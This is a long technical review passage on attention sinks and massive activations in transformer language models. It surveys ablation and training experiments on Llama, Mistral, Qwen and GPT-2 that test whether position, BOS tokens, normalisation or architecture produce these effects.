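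The sink can also begin before the massive activation. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues observed a sink in the attention block of layer 7, which runs before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activation. They attribute this early sink to a direction the first token's vector had already acquired. Massive activations strengthen and stabilise attention sinks in Llama-style models, but sinks can also form in other ways, as seen in models trained with different designs.

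### Later tokens read a key and a value vector

When a token attends to the first token, it receives a share of that token's value vector, $v_1 = W_V \tilde h_1$, rather than its residual stream. Chen and colleagues found that the first token's normalised vector lies mostly in directions that $W_V$ shrinks to almost nothing, so $v_1$ is close to zero. Attention therefore does not copy the massive activation to later tokens, however strongly they attend to the first. If a token gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to others, nearly all of the head's output comes from the others.

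During cached generation, the cache stores only the first token's key and value vectors, so the token's residual stream no longer exists when the model processes later tokens. These vectors have normal sizes because the model computes them after normalisation.

Chen and colleagues tested whether these key and value vectors are sufficient. They averaged the vectors over 64 text samples. Then they zeroed the affected tokens' activations just before the last matrix of the amplifying block, which kept the massive activations out of the residual stream. In each later layer they inserted the average key and value vectors, and near the end of the network they restored an average residual stream for these tokens.

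The replacement made almost no difference to performance. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.48 in LLaMA-2-7B, from 3.32 to 3.33 in LLaMA-2-70B and from 5.32 to 5.35 in Mistral-7B-v0.3. Mistral's average accuracy on eight common-sense tests fell slightly, from 66.9% to 65.8%. Because the same stored vectors were used for every text, these results are strong evidence that later tokens get very little information about a particular text's meaning from these key and value vectors.

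*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations* found large values at every token in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The feed-forward blocks run separately at each token and can produce these values there, so attention did not necessarily spread them from the first token.

### What the large activation might be for

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed that massive activations act as bias terms, constants that a model adds regardless of the input. Performance hardly changed when they replaced the values with averages over many texts, which is good evidence that the values are constants. Setting the values to zero badly damaged performance, but this result is harder to interpret because zeroing the massive channels also makes every other channel far larger after normalisation. The first token then has an ordinary key and an ordinary value vector, and later tokens may receive content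 that they would normally ignore. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* provides further support for the proposal, noting that massive activations do not form in models trained with explicit bias parameters.

Unlike a bias, a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to a head's output. Many researchers therefore think that the first token lets a head do nothing, by absorbing the attention that softmax forces the head to give out.

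This explanation has the best direct support. GPT-2 contains induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Li found that three of these heads give between 79% and 97% of their attention to the BOS token on ordinary text. When the text is a random sequence repeated twice, the induction heads still attend to the BOS token during the first copy. During the second copy, they shift 84% to 93% of their attention to the matching place in the first. The heads thus seem to attend to the BOS token by default until they have something to copy.

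*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model must act when a trigger token appears and otherwise do nothing. It proves that any one-layer softmax model that makes almost no errors on this task must give nearly all its attention to the BOS token wherever there is no trigger. ReLU attention weights can all be zero, so a model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task without a sink. The theorem does not cover models with many layers, where heads and feed-forward blocks could cancel unwanted outputs.

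A sink in the attention pattern does not by itself show that a head is doing nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish heads that do nothing from heads that broadcast, meaning that they add the same substantial vector to many tokens. The length of the sink's value vector distinguishes the two. Suppose the sink receives a share $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, no value vector is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. Then

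$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, $V$ is 1 and the output is at most 0.05, the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.11. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in a large vision transformer. Sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while many in deeper layers had vectors of normal length. Vision transformers usually have no causal mask, so the proportions may be quite different in language models. A broadcasting sink whose vector is the same for every text would be the kind of bias term that Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed, so both explanations could be right for different heads.

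Federico Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that attention sinks limit how much attention mixes information between tokens. Without this limit, many layers of averaging could make the tokens' vectors too similar to be useful. If a head gives 80% of its attention to a first token with a near-zero value vector, only 20% is left for mixing the other tokens.

Li's measurements are consistent with this idea. Li estimated how much differences between tokens can temporarily grow when a model applies the same attention pattern repeatedly. In 86% of GPT-2's heads and 99.7% of Llama-3-8B's, the growth was significantly smaller than when the pattern's weights were shuffled. When Li fixed the three massive channels in Llama-3-8B, the growth estimate rose from 1.4 to 7.4, where 1 is the minimum.

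But residual connections also prevent excessive mixing. In a calculation with GPT-2's average attention patterns, the largest difference between tokens remaining after 12 layers was 0.0005 of its original size without residual connections and 0.41 with a simple form of them. The danger of excessive mixing may therefore be smaller than it appears from attention weights alone, although the calculation used patterns from a model that already has sinks.

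The first token might also serve as a reference point. Peng and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both describe its nearly constant key this way, and Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri had described attention sinks as anchors in 2025. In this role, the first token sets a threshold, because a head attends to a content token only if that token's score is close to or above the first token's. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that heads with a sink otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, so the sink may help these heads ignore distant text. Measurements of keys show that a fixed reference is available, but it is hard to tell whether a head is using it as a reference or doing nothing, because a head that does nothing also relies on the first token outscoring the rest.

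*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations* proposes that massive activations make a network robust to small changes in its input. A ReLU neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, and the distance from a vector $x$ to this boundary is

$$\frac{\lvert w \cdot x + b \rvert}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

For $w = (0.5, 1)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (1, -0.2)$, the distance is 0.27. If the first value of $x$ is 100 instead of 1, the distance is about 45, so a small change to the input is much less likely to switch the neuron.

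The paper tested this by setting the four largest activations in a small GPT model to zero. The share of predictions that stayed the same under a deliberate attack on the input fell from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 57%. But accuracy without an attack also fell, from 63% to 26%, and a badly damaged model may be fragile for other reasons. The theory also leaves out normalisation, which in a transformer rescales the vector before it reaches the neurons. Above all, the GPT and Pythia models in these experiments have large values at every token. In Llama 2, large values occur at only a few tokens, so they could directly protect only the neurons at those tokens.

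## Experiments that test position against meaning

Recordings show which tokens have massive activations but not why, because several possible causes coincide at the first position. The token there has a fixed position number, can attend only to itself, and in many models is always the BOS token. To separate these possible causes, researchers change one of them in a trained model and keep the others fixed. In almost every such test, the meaning of the first token does not matter, and the factor that does matter varies by model.

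### Putting every token in first place

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary entry of seven models in the first position and checked whether it produced a massive activation in the middle layers.

| Model | Vocabulary entries | Entries without a massive activation | Share with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 113 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 111 | 99.65% |
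| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 300 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 2,477 | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 2,419 | 98.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 106 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 112 | 99.93% |

The same entries rarely produce massive activations at later positions. The word "river" produces one when it opens a text but almost never later, so its meaning cannot be the cause.

The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their random initial values, probably because the characters occurred too seldom for training to change them. Being first is therefore not quite enough, since the fixed linear map that attention applies to first tokens can move thousands of them in the same direction only if their embeddings have something in common, and apparently only trained embeddings do.

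In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) changed the whole text instead of one token. They measured the sink rate, the share of a model's attention heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. Replacing natural text with random tokens lowered the sink rate only from 92% to 90% in LLaMA2-7B, from 99% to 91% in LLaMA3-8B and from 77% to 70% in GPT2-XL. The drop was larger in Mistral-7B, from 97% to 75%. The sink rate was almost the same across 17 sources of natural text, including patents, emails and computer code.

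### Why full stops and newlines can behave like first tokens

Some later tokens also have massive activations, and the identity of those tokens does matter. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups. LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2 have massive activations only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or newline. The third group, which includes LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Falcon-40B, has them at several kinds of punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

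According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, full stops and newlines are processed much like a first token. Their embeddings tend to be large in the channels where RMSNorm's learned weights are large, so their vectors are unusually long after normalisation. As a result, in many heads of the early attention blocks, a full stop attends mostly to itself, whatever precedes it. Its attention output is then almost entirely its own value vector, as it would be at the first position, and the amplifying block responds in the same way.

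Self-attention of this kind should weaken as a text gets longer. Suppose a head weights a full stop 100 times as heavily as any other token. The full stop then places 92% of its attention on itself if nine tokens precede it, but only 9% if 999 do. This could be why Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the affected tokens in Mixtral-8x7B are mostly near the beginning of a 4,096-token input.

The explanation fits LLaMA2-7B less well, because only the first full stop or newline in that model has massive activations. A second full stop might divide its attention between itself and the first one, but both have the same value vector in the first layer, so the attention output would hardly change, and something else must distinguish the two.

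### Deleting early tokens or their massive values

The earlier experiment with Llama-2-13B's cache showed that later tokens depend heavily on the first four. To test whether this was because of what those tokens said or because they came first, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with newlines, which carry no information about the book. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as the 5.40 with the original words. The special behaviour of newlines does not explain this result, because Llama-2-13B has massive activations only at the first position.

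The model doesn't need the original beginning of the text either. Xiao and colleagues also tried discarding the cache and processing the most recent tokens again as if they were a new text. This is slow, but the predictions are good because the model has a first token again.

Deleting the first token does so much damage because the remaining attention weights must still sum to one. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, removing that token makes every other weight ten times as large. Since the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output also becomes about ten times as large.

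Removing the first tokens from the cache harms some models more than others. With a 2,048-token cache, Xiao and colleagues found that keeping the first four tokens lowered perplexity from 17.90 to 12.12 in Falcon-7B and from 460 to 15 in MPT-7B. Keeping only the first token was enough to get this improvement in both models. With a 4,096-token cache, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 without the first tokens, 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. The researchers think Llama-2-7B learned to use several tokens because its training texts did not all begin with the same one.

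Sun, Chen and colleagues left the tokens in place and changed only their massive activations. They made this change once, in the layer where the massive activations first appear, and then ran the remaining layers normally. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
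| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

In LLaMA2-7B, setting four massive activations (unusually large values) to zero ruins the model, while zeroing four ordinary values does no harm. The model still works when the massive activations are replaced with their averages from 100 other texts, so it does not need them to carry information about the current text. This experiment does not test why a particular token has massive activations, because the averages were put at tokens that already had them.

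### Removing or moving the BOS token

When a model's input always starts with a BOS token, the sink could depend on that token's learned embedding. Removing the token hardly affects the sink in Llama-3.1-8B but almost eliminates it in Mistral-7B-v0.3. Peng and colleagues also tested two smaller Llama models, which behave like the larger one. The table gives the sink rates across all layers and with the first two excluded.

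| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | Third layer onwards, with BOS | Third layer onwards, without BOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 89% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 79% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87% | 2% | 88% | 2% |

After the first two layers of the Llama models, an ordinary first word serves just as well as the BOS token.

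*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports a complementary test that swapped the BOS token with the sixteenth token of a 64-token text. A head counts towards the sink rate of both positions if each receives more than 30% of its attention.

| Model | First position, normal order | First position, BOS moved | BOS at position 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
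| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% |

The Llama models have two sinks after the swap, one at the first position and one at the BOS token. In Mistral, most of the sink moves with the BOS token.

An end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a document, can have a similar effect. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a model with ordinary attention has a sink at the first position when the text contains no such token. Inserting the token elsewhere made it the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of tests, and the first position was no longer dominant.

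Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to its sliding attention window, which hides the first token from most later tokens in a long training text. In their account, Mistral never developed a sink tied to the first position because it would have been of little use in such texts.

The argument is incomplete because the window stops later tokens from attending to the first position, whether or not it holds a BOS token. It would work if BOS tokens also occurred in the middle of Mistral's training inputs. Developers often join several documents into one input, and a BOS token at the start of each document would give later tokens an attention sink inside their window.

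Training can produce the same dependence without a sliding window. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Federico Barbero and colleagues trained models in which every token could attend to the first one. If the BOS token had always been first during training, removing it afterwards eliminated the sink and made predictions worse. Otherwise, the models used whatever token came first as the sink.

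This second account fits the disappearance of Mistral's sink but not the effect on its predictions. Peng and colleagues found that removing the BOS token on texts of up to 64 tokens slightly improved Mistral's loss, from 2.44 to 2.39, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79. Knowing where BOS tokens occurred in Mistral's training data would help to decide between the two accounts, because the sliding-window account requires them to appear in the middle of inputs and the other requires them to appear only at the beginning.

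### Repeating one token

A text that consists of one repeated word separates being first from having a different past. Suppose the input to a Llama model is "river river river", without a BOS token. Rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream, so all three tokens enter the first layer with the same vector and have the same value vector $v$. The encoding does affect the attention weights $a_{t,s}$, but these always sum to one:

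$$o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} a_{t,s}\, v = v \sum_{s=1}^{t} a_{t,s} = v$$

Every token therefore gets the same attention output. The feed-forward block maps equal inputs to equal outputs, so all three tokens also enter the second layer with the same vector, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Every copy of "river" has the same residual stream, so if the first copy has a massive activation, the others do too.

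Gu and colleagues proved this for rotary encoding, for models without positional encoding, and for ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. They also showed that a long enough repetition leaves no sink in a rotary model. If every attention score lies between $-\xi$ and $\xi$, no single one of $t$ identical tokens can receive a weight above

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1}$$

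For $\xi = 3$, the limit is 86% with 64 tokens and 9% with 4,096. In practice, the sink disappears at much shorter lengths. With 64 copies of a random token, the sink rate was 0% in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT2-XL still had a rate of 62%, because its position vectors make the copies different.

With repeated tokens, the sink rate can fall to zero because every other token becomes like the first, and they all share the attention. Fu and colleagues found that each repeated token had the statistics of a sink token in both Qwen3-4B, which uses rotary encoding, and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi.

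*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* adds a variation in which one different token interrupts the repetition. In Llama-3.2-3B, the copies before the interruption had massive activations and the copies after it did not. When the different token came third, for example, the first two tokens both had massive activations. The second token has a different position number from the first and can divide its attention between two tokens, but like the first, it receives a single unmixed value vector. This is good evidence that the unmixed output matters more than the position number or self-attention as such. The effect was similar in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, weaker in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and almost absent in Pythia-1B.

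In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) considered a fixed opening followed by $n$ copies of one token. They proved that as $n$ grows, the last copy's vector approaches the one the token would have if it were the entire text. If attention is spread evenly, a five-token opening receives a third of it after 10 copies but only 0.5% after 1,000. Diluting the opening takes more copies in heads that give it extra weight.

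The number of copies needed to produce a sink, and the neurons responsible, varied among the models. Layers are numbered from 1 here.

| Model | Copies needed | Layer | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 3 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 2 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 | 7310, 8572 |

To find these neurons, Yona and colleagues looked for the ones that add the longest vectors to the residual stream at the BOS token. Setting these candidates to zero made the residual stream vectors much shorter both at the BOS token and at the repeated tokens, so the same neurons produce the large values in both places. The neurons for LLaMA-2-7B and Llama-3-8B match those that Mao and colleagues found with a different method in LLaMA-2-7B and in DeepSeek-R1-8B, a fine-tuned Llama model.

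Yona and colleagues also examined how LLaMA-2-7B's first layer prepares the input for these neurons. For most tokens, the token's own query and key are nearly at right angles, so it attends mainly to other tokens, but the first token has no others and must attend to itself. After this attention block, a single neuron, number 912 of the first layer, could distinguish first tokens from later ones. Different attention heads create this distinction for different groups of tokens. If a text opens with two different tokens from the same group, both can acquire large vectors, so exact repetition is not necessary. The researchers found this arrangement only in LLaMA-2.

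Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not produce sinks in LLaMA-2-7B. Nearly every token has a massive activation in this model when it comes first, and the theorem guarantees that a repeated token eventually approaches the state it has in first position. The most likely explanation is that these words need more repetitions.

The researchers then held neuron 7890 at a normal value at every token except the first. This prevented the effect of repetition and left performance on ordinary tests almost unchanged. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, went from 57.12% to 57.13%. The change should also suppress the neuron's response to the first full stop, so LLaMA-2-7B probably does not need a massive activation there as long as it has one at the first token. However, the researchers did not hold neuron 10411 fixed, and it may still have produced part of the activation at the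 full stop.

### Barring a later token from attending backwards

If a first token is special because its attention output is unmixed, then a token in the middle of a text should become special when its output is unmixed too. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* tests this on Llama-2-7B. The experiment let the eleventh token attend only to itself, while all later tokens could attend to everything before them as usual. The eleventh token became a new attention sink, and the same intervention worked in Llama-3-8B.

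This experiment gives the most direct evidence against absolute position as the explanation in these models, because the token kept its position, identity and rotary encoding and lost only its access to earlier tokens.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* extends the test to five models, using the sixteenth token of texts without a BOS token.

| Model | Sink rate at position 16, normal attention | Sink rate at position 16, self-attention only |
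| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 15% |

The token also acquired massive activations, though again less strongly in Mistral. Restricting its attention in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect, whereas restricting it in three middle or late layers produced almost none. This agrees with the weight analyses, which place the source of massive activations near the beginning of the network.

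Another experiment in the paper tested the rotary encoding by giving the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The sink rate hardly changed, going from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama-2-7B and from 82% to 79% in Qwen2-7B. The models therefore do not identify the first token by the rotation of its key, although the experiment did not change the queries and so cannot rule out every influence of rotary encoding.

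*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* goes on to ask which property of the unmixed output is responsible. Its second experiment let the eleventh token attend normally but changed its attention output $o$ to

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over many random tokens. Increasing $\lambda$ turned the token into a sink. As a control, the researchers multiplied the whole output by $\lambda$, and no sink appeared. The paper concludes that high variance is the trigger.

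That conclusion does not follow, because both versions have the same variance. The control output can be rewritten as

$$\lambda o = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu) + (\lambda - 1)\,\mu$$

which differs from $o'$ only by a constant, and adding a constant does not affect variance. What differs is the direction. The first intervention enlarges the part of the output that is specific to this token and leaves the shared part $\mu$ alone, whereas the control enlarges both equally.

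Averaging over earlier tokens shrinks the specific part and preserves the shared one, the reverse of the first intervention. In the simplified model of Peng and colleagues, with a shared part of length 0.5 and even attention, the specific part has length 0.87 at the first token and 0.26 at the eleventh. Setting $\lambda$ to 3.3 restores the eleventh token's specific part to 0.87. The control does the same but also raises the shared part to 1.66, so their ratio still differs from the first token's. The experiment therefore supports the view that the first token's direction, rather than its variance or length, activates the amplifying neurons.

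### The source of the sink in GPT-2

In GPT-2, the sink could also come from the learned position vector $p_1$. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the effect of this vector in the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters).

Their explanation starts with a constant in the attention formula. GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query, so the score that token $t$ gives to token $s$ includes the term

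$$b_Q \cdot (W_K \tilde h_s)$$

The term depends on the token being attended to, but not on the token attending to it. If it is large for the first token, every later token will favour the first one, regardless of the text's content.

The first layer's feed-forward block makes the term large. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the processed position signal at position $i$ as $p_i + \mathrm{FF}(p_i)$, where $\mathrm{FF}$ is that block. At the first position, this signal has extreme values in channels 138, 378 and 447. In later layers, the query biases and key matrices together give these channels unusually large weights.

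The researchers tested this account on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, made up of film reviews, maths problems and computer code. In layers 4 to 11 of 12, they measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each input to the first position.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position | Share of normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.3% | 100% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 1.7% | 3.0% |
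| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 55.7% | 99.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% | 17.5% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% | 44.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 28.3% | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme channels | 36.7% | 65.2% |
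| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 56.3% | 100% |

Erasing the first token's identity does not affect the attention sink, but changing its position vector destroys the sink. The effect is stronger than the percentages suggest, because the first position would receive 3.4% of the later tokens' attention on average even if they spread it evenly. Replacing the position vector leaves the first position with half of that, and swapping the processed signals leaves it with about as much as any other token.

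Both swaps change the output of the first layer's feed-forward block. In the first, the researchers measured the component of the output at position 1 that lies in the direction of that position's processed signal. They replaced this component with one of the same size in the direction of position 2's signal, then made the opposite change at position 2. In the second swap, they did the same with the directions of the raw vectors.

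Both swaps leave the original position vectors in the residual stream. The first swap therefore shows that the raw vector $p_1$ cannot produce a sink without its processed form. The second swap is weaker evidence because it may have changed little if the block's output has only a small component in the direction of the raw vectors.

These results also show that an unmixed attention output is not enough to produce the sink in GPT-2. In all of these experiments, the first token could attend only to itself, as in a Llama model, yet the sink disappeared when the position vector changed. The 9.9% that remains after removing all position vectors is about three times the even share, so the causal mask may contribute somewhat. However, the model was not trained to work without position vectors and could be behaving abnormally.

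The bias and the three channels explain only part of the sink. Setting the query biases to zero leaves almost half of it, and zeroing the key weights for the extreme channels leaves nearly two thirds. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model must contribute.

Gu and colleagues had already moved the sink in GPT2-XL by swapping position vectors. They used repeated tokens, so the copies differed only in their position vectors and the effects of those vectors. Before the swap, the sink rate at the first position was 62%. After they swapped the first and fifth position vectors, the rate was 1.4% at the first position and 58% at the fifth. When they swapped the first vector with one from a later position, up to the twenty-fifth, the sink rate at that later position was at least 50%. The token with the vector $p_1$ became the sink even though other tokens came before it.

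### Three meanings of position

The effect of position thus has different sources in different models. In GPT-2, it comes from a learned position vector, and moving that vector moves the sink. In Llama, it comes from an attention output that does not mix different value vectors. The first token always has such an output, but a later token can have one too if tokens are repeated or the mask is changed. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, most of the effect comes from the BOS token, which is normally first.

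These differences matter when an input contains several documents and a mask prevents tokens from attending to earlier documents. In a Llama model, the first word of every document should then have massive activations and act as an attention sink for the words after it. In GPT-2, this should happen only if position numbers restart with each document. In Mistral, each document would need its own BOS token. Given the same input, a neuron in one model could therefore seem to respond to the start of every document, while a neuron in another seems to respond only to the start of the input.

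Even in Llama, massive activations depend on a token's embedding as well as its position. Tokens with untrained embeddings can fail to produce them in first position, and full stops can produce them later in the text. Neither exception requires the model to represent what the text is about.

Ran-Milo and colleagues infer from the variety of mechanisms that attention sinks meet some general need of the architecture, and that training builds them from whatever components are available. Llama models have sinks without GPT-2's learned position vectors, and other models have them without query biases or feed-forward blocks. Experiments on trained models can identify the components involved, but they cannot show what training would have built if one had been missing from the start.

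## Models trained with different designs

Researchers train models that differ in a single design choice to find out which choices lead to positional neurons and attention sinks. In these experiments, both formed without any positional encoding. Sinks became rare when attention heads had another way to add nothing, and they no longer formed at a fixed position when the model had no causal mask.

### Training without positional encoding

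Voita and colleagues trained two versions of the 125-million-parameter OPT model, one with learned position vectors and one without. They trained both for 300,000 batches on an open copy of GPT-2's training data, which has 3 billion tokens, compared with 180 billion for the original OPT. The version without position vectors still developed many strongly positional neurons, so the causal mask provides enough information about position for them to form. But it had no oscillatory neurons, which switch on and off repeatedly as the position increases. Its positional neurons mostly indicate whether a token comes before or after some boundary.

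The kind of signal the mask provides may explain this. Averaging over the preceding text produces quantities such as $1/t$, which fall steadily, so a neuron that switches when such a quantity crosses a threshold switches only once. GPT-2's position vectors lie on a helix, so a neuron that reads them can rise and fall many times without further computation. No one seems to have tested this explanation, which also requires OPT's vectors to have a similar shape. Training time may matter too. Oscillatory neurons appear late in training even in models with position vectors, so a model without the vectors might need more training.

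Gu and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment for attention sinks on Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. The sink rate is again the share of heads that put more than 30% of their attention on the first token.

| Positional encoding | Sink rate | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 3.81 |
| Fixed sine-wave vectors | 33% | 3.74 |
| Learned position vectors | 33% | 3.79 |
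| Relative encoding | 36% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 21% | 3.71 |
| Rotary | 18% | 3.73 |

The model with relative encoding trained badly, so its sink rate is not very informative. Among the others, the two that add position vectors to the residual stream have the highest rates, perhaps because training can use the vectors as a second way to identify the first token. GPT-2's sink depends on its first position vector, but sinks can form without such vectors, since the model trained without them also has one.

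### Moving the sink by changing the training data

Gu and colleagues also changed the tokens at the start of every training sequence. Replacing the first token with a random one raised the sink rate at the first position from 18% to 27%, and replacing only the second raised it to 21%. Replacing both moved the sink to the second position, where the rate was 14%, compared with 2% at the first. The first token was still the only one in that model whose attention output included nothing from other tokens, so the sink does not always form where the causal mask makes a token easiest to recognise.

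Peng and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The model has to use the first token both as a sink and to predict the second token. If a BOS token always comes first, the best prediction is the same for every text, and the model learns it quickly. If an ordinary word comes first, the prediction depends on the word, and learning it interferes with forming the sink. Results from their 1-billion-parameter models fit this explanation. After 20 billion training tokens, the sink rate was 36% with a BOS token and 10% without one, but after 100 billion it was 77% and 80%. The explanation also fits the higher sink rate with a random first token, which carries no information about the next word, but it doesn't explain why the sink moves to the second position when the first two tokens are both random.

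A token that is fixed near the start of every training sequence can also become the sink. Gu and colleagues found this when they put the same token in the second or third position. Fu and colleagues placed a fixed mask token at various positions during pre-training. At position 2 it replaced the first token as the sink, but from about position 16 onwards the first token remained the sink.

The number of tokens that can attend to a position does not explain that limit well on its own, because even in a sequence of 512 tokens, 97% can attend to position 16. However, the tokens at positions 2 to 15 cannot, and they also need a sink for unwanted attention. If the model forms one at the first position for them, every later token can use it too, and a second sink adds nothing. When the mask token is at position 2, the only token before it is the first, which can attend only to itself and does not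 need a sink.

Gu and colleagues also trained models with different attention masks. Models with a sliding window had a sink at the first token of the text, but usually not at the earliest token that a later query could attend to. That token had already attended to a window of preceding text, so its attention output was mixed. No sink formed when the window was small enough. In another variant, the first five tokens made up a prefix in which every token could attend to every other. The sink then appeared at one of these five tokens, not always the first, and the massive activation appeared at the same token.

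### Separating massive activations from sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, add up to 10 billion. Their sink ratio is similar to the sink rate, but it counts a head if any position in the first half of a 64-token input receives more than 30% of the head's attention.

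| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Plain GELU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra output normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
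| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One attention gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Constant gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Gate that depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
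| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

The normalisation experiments show most clearly that sinks do not need massive activations. Normalising each block's output means it can add at most 64 to a channel before the learned weights are applied, so activations in the thousands are much harder to reach. The largest activation fell to 520, while the sink ratio barely changed.

Another model was trained with DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm. Under RMSNorm, a huge value in one channel shrinks the others, which gives the first token nearly the same vector in every text. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a huge value doesn't have this effect. The model had no massive activations but more sinks than the baseline, and its first token was still the sink. Training therefore seems to produce massive activations because of how normalisation transforms them, and it can create a sink without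 them.

The type of feed-forward block affects how quickly the large values appear. SwiGLU and GELU blocks produce them in one step, while linear blocks and attention blocks build up smaller ones over several layers. The model with GELU blocks had a higher sink ratio than the baseline at the same perplexity.

Head size has a larger effect on the sink ratio. Cutting each head from 128 dimensions to 8 reduced the ratio to 4.1% but raised perplexity to 11.3. Adding more heads to make up for the lost capacity gave a ratio of 11.0% and a perplexity of 10.7. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the first token's key from the others. That is plausible, but the small-head models also predicted worse, and models that trained poorly for other reasons, such as a very low learning rate, had fewer sinks too.

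Training length and weight decay also affect attention sinks and massive activations differently. Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and halved the largest activation to 1,848. Removing weight decay lowered the sink ratio but more than tripled the largest activation. That increase fits the earlier calculation that weight decay counteracts massive activations during training.

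The context-length result is harder to interpret. The models still received whole texts, but training counted prediction errors only at later positions. Counting errors only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 reduced the sink ratio to 13.0%, and counting them only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 reduced it to 1.2%. Limiting the maximum length to 256 tokens instead left the ratio at 42.1%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly support prediction from short contexts by letting a head ignore distant text.

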